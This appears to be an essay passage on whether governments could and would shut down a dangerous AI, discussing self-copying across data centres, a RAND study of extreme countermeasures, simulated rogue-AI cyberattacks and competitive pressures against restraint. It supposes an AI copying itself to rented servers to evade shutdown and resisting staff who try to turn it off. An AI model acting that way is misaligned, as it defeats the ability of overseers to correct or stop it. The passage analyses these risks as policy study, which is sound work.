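An AI is easiest to stop while it runs only on computers that its developers control. Once it has copies elsewhere, someone has to find them to stop it. Models like Claude already run in many data centres. Anthropic uses New Carlisle and also Colossus 1, which belongs to another company, SpaceXAI.

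Being able to copy itself would not make an AI self-sufficient. If it copied itself to 1,000 rented servers, it would be harder to find, but every copy would still need electricity, working chips and somebody to replace broken parts. Cotra notes that AI could also fit more copies onto the same hardware by making smaller versions of itself, though it would need more machines once it ran out of such improvements. An AI's ability to copy itself therefore makes premise 5 less likely to hold, because people would have more copies to find, but doesn't affect premise 1.

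*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND study, deals with the worst case, in which a dangerous AI has already spread around the world. It considers three extreme measures that one government could in principle take quickly and alone: an electromagnetic pulse from high above the Earth, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools. According to Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), the study found that none of them was reliable and all of them could cause catastrophic collateral damage. Deep News is an investors' news feed and may have simplified the findings, and Vermeer calls the study preliminary. But the conclusion is plausible, since the first two measures would disable electronics and communications that people also need.

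A destructive measure is much harder to justify when it is unlikely to work. In the earlier example of a regional blackout, cutting the power had a 50 per cent chance of stopping a takeover. If the chance were only 10 per cent, the blackout would on average kill as many people as it saved, even if officials were certain that a takeover was under way.

They might also be unsure who was attacking. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to know was who was responsible, because that would affect how other countries responded. If officials mistook the AI for a foreign government, they might retaliate against a country whose help they needed to shut it down.

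RAND's exercise was a simulation, and its three measures were meant for an emergency that people had failed to prevent. The exercise does not rule out stopping an AI earlier by ordinary means, such as having a data centre's own staff turn it off. Stopping an AI becomes much harder once copies are running in several countries, so whether people can shut it down depends heavily on how soon they decide to do it.

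### Would they be willing to?

The Gulf strikes showed on a small scale how disruptive a shutdown could be. Damage to three sites, only part of one company's network, interrupted banking and payments across a region. The disruption from a shutdown will grow as more businesses hand work to AI, and a government might eventually agree that a system was dangerous but still be unable to face shutting it down.

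Armies will find it especially hard to shut down an AI system they suspect. Kahn cites reports that the American military used Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during the strikes on Iran. To shut down such a system during a war, a government would have to give up a military advantage immediately because of a danger it could not yet prove.

Competition between countries adds to the pressure. According to Forethought, Binder thinks it makes restraint unstable. His growth estimate helps to explain why. If two equal economies could both double every year and one stopped growing for three years, it would end up an eighth the size of the other. Its leaders would know this when deciding whether to stop, and they would also know that a larger economy could support a larger army.

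OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their own training in 2026, even though they were competing with each other and with companies that kept going. This is evidence that AI companies can show some restraint despite commercial pressure.

The pauses in training are much weaker evidence that people could shut down an AI during a conflict. The companies controlled the computers, their own staff carried out the decision, and no AI was trying to prevent it. Pausing training delays a future product, whereas turning off a model in use takes away something customers already depend on. The pauses were also temporary, so the companies could expect to recover most of what they gave up. They would have been a stronger test of premise 5 if the companies had also turned off a widely used system, or if staff had rehearsed a shutdown against a simulated AI trying to stop them.

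*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that countries halt dangerous advances in AI but keep the safe applications that people already use. Governments might find this easier to accept than a full shutdown, because hospitals and banks could carry on as before. The halt would have to come before anyone built a dangerous system, and countries would have to trust or check one another. It would also do little to reduce people's existing dependence on AI, and companies could go on using today's AI to automate power stations and factories.
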